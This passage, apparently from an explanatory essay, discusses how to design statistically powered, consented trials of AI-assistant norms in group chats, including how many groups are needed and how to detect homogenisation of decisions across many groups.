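Detecting an effect a third as large takes nine times as many groups. Few experiments on AI in groups have close to the number of groups in the second row. With 46 groups per condition, the hiring experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 or more. Li and colleagues had about 130 groups per condition and report an over 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3. This formula gives about 68%, although adjusting for members' starting views and backgrounds would raise that to 80% if those factors explained about a quarter of the variation in scores.

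Researchers need fewer groups if each one works both with and without the norm, in random order, as in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. The formula then loses its factor of 2, and G becomes the total number of groups. This gives 88 groups for d = 0.3 and 785 for d = 0.1, where d now refers to differences within the same group. However, habits a group learns with the norm may carry over into the round without it.

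The formula counts groups because, as in the charity experiment, people who have talked to one another don't give independent answers. Suppose half of the variation in people's answers lies between groups. Three members of a group then provide as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent people. An analyst who treated them as three independent people would make the margins of error too small, and the risk of finding an effect where none exists would be about 17% instead of 5%.

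Researchers can run these experiments on open platforms such as Deliberate Lab and GRAIL. The charity experiment and the reflection experiment by Li and colleagues used Deliberate Lab, which hosts many live group chats at once and lets researchers add AI facilitators. These platforms make it practical to recruit 3,000 groups, but the participants are usually paid strangers who talk for a few minutes and never meet again. A norm that works for them may fail in a team whose members have known each other for years.

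### Testing norms in real products

A company whose assistant is already in thousands of group chats could test norms on groups with a shared history. It would randomly assign each group a norm and keep it fixed, since members would notice if the assistant's behavior changed between messages. People who belong to several groups complicate this, because they may learn in one channel to ask quiet colleagues for their views and then do the same in another. The safest solution is to assign one norm to a whole workplace, but the sample size is then the number of workplaces.

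One trial can test several norms. If researchers randomly decide, separately for each norm, whether a group's assistant recaps the discussion, invites quiet members to speak or raises objections, there are eight combinations, and every group contributes to the estimate for each norm. The same 3,140 groups could then test all three norms, as long as the effect of one doesn't depend heavily on the others.

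The company should publish the main outcomes it will measure and its planned analysis before the trial starts, because products record hundreds of statistics and some will appear to improve by chance. Message counts and return visits are easy to collect, but a group may send more messages because the AI has confused it. It would be better to have volunteers do a hidden profile task in their usual group, with facts that the assistant doesn't have. The analysis should include groups that switched the assistant off. Otherwise, if a norm drives people away, the results would come only from those who liked it.

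For real decisions, the most useful evidence may come months later. Researchers could ask each member privately whether they would make the same choice again, and whether anyone had known something important that the group never heard. Three months after the tenants hired Northside, Piotr's answer would reveal a failure that no politeness score could detect. The same survey could ask whether quiet members still take part and whether the group can now have a good discussion without the AI.

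Everyone in the group would have to consent, including people who join later. If anyone refused, the group would keep the standard assistant and stay out of the trial. At work, people may feel unable to refuse, so employers shouldn't learn who declined or see any individual's scores. The company could score messages on its own systems and give outside researchers only the scores, combining results for small groups so that nobody can identify individuals. These rules would make participants less typical of all users, but a trial without them would repeat the main wrong of the Reddit study, whose subjects never agreed to take part.

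### When thousands of groups hear the same AI

A norm can improve the average group's decisions and still do harm visible only across many groups. Suppose 100 buildings are choosing between the same roofing firms, and each has a 20% chance of hiring a bad one. If their mistakes are independent, about 20 will hire a bad firm. An AI that is wrong 15% of the time would improve the average. But if it gives every building the same advice, there is a 15% chance that all 100 hire the same bad firm.

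Using several models might not help much. Hewitt and colleagues found no clear differences in how their six models changed people's opinions. Kroner Dale and colleagues call this encouraging, but it also gives less reason to hope that competition between developers will keep groups' conclusions varied. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, which is too few to rule out moderate differences on any one topic.

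To test whether an AI makes groups' decisions more alike, a trial can give the same question to many groups, some with the AI and some without. Flechtner measures diversity as the average distance between members' survey answers, and researchers could use the same formula for the distance between groups' final decisions. If the groups with an AI end up closer together, researchers would need to find out why. On a hidden profile task, they may all have found the right answer, which would be a success, but on a question such as how to divide money between charities, the AI's preferences may have replaced the groups' own. If the decisions are roughly normally distributed, detecting a 10% narrower spread takes about 700 groups in each condition.
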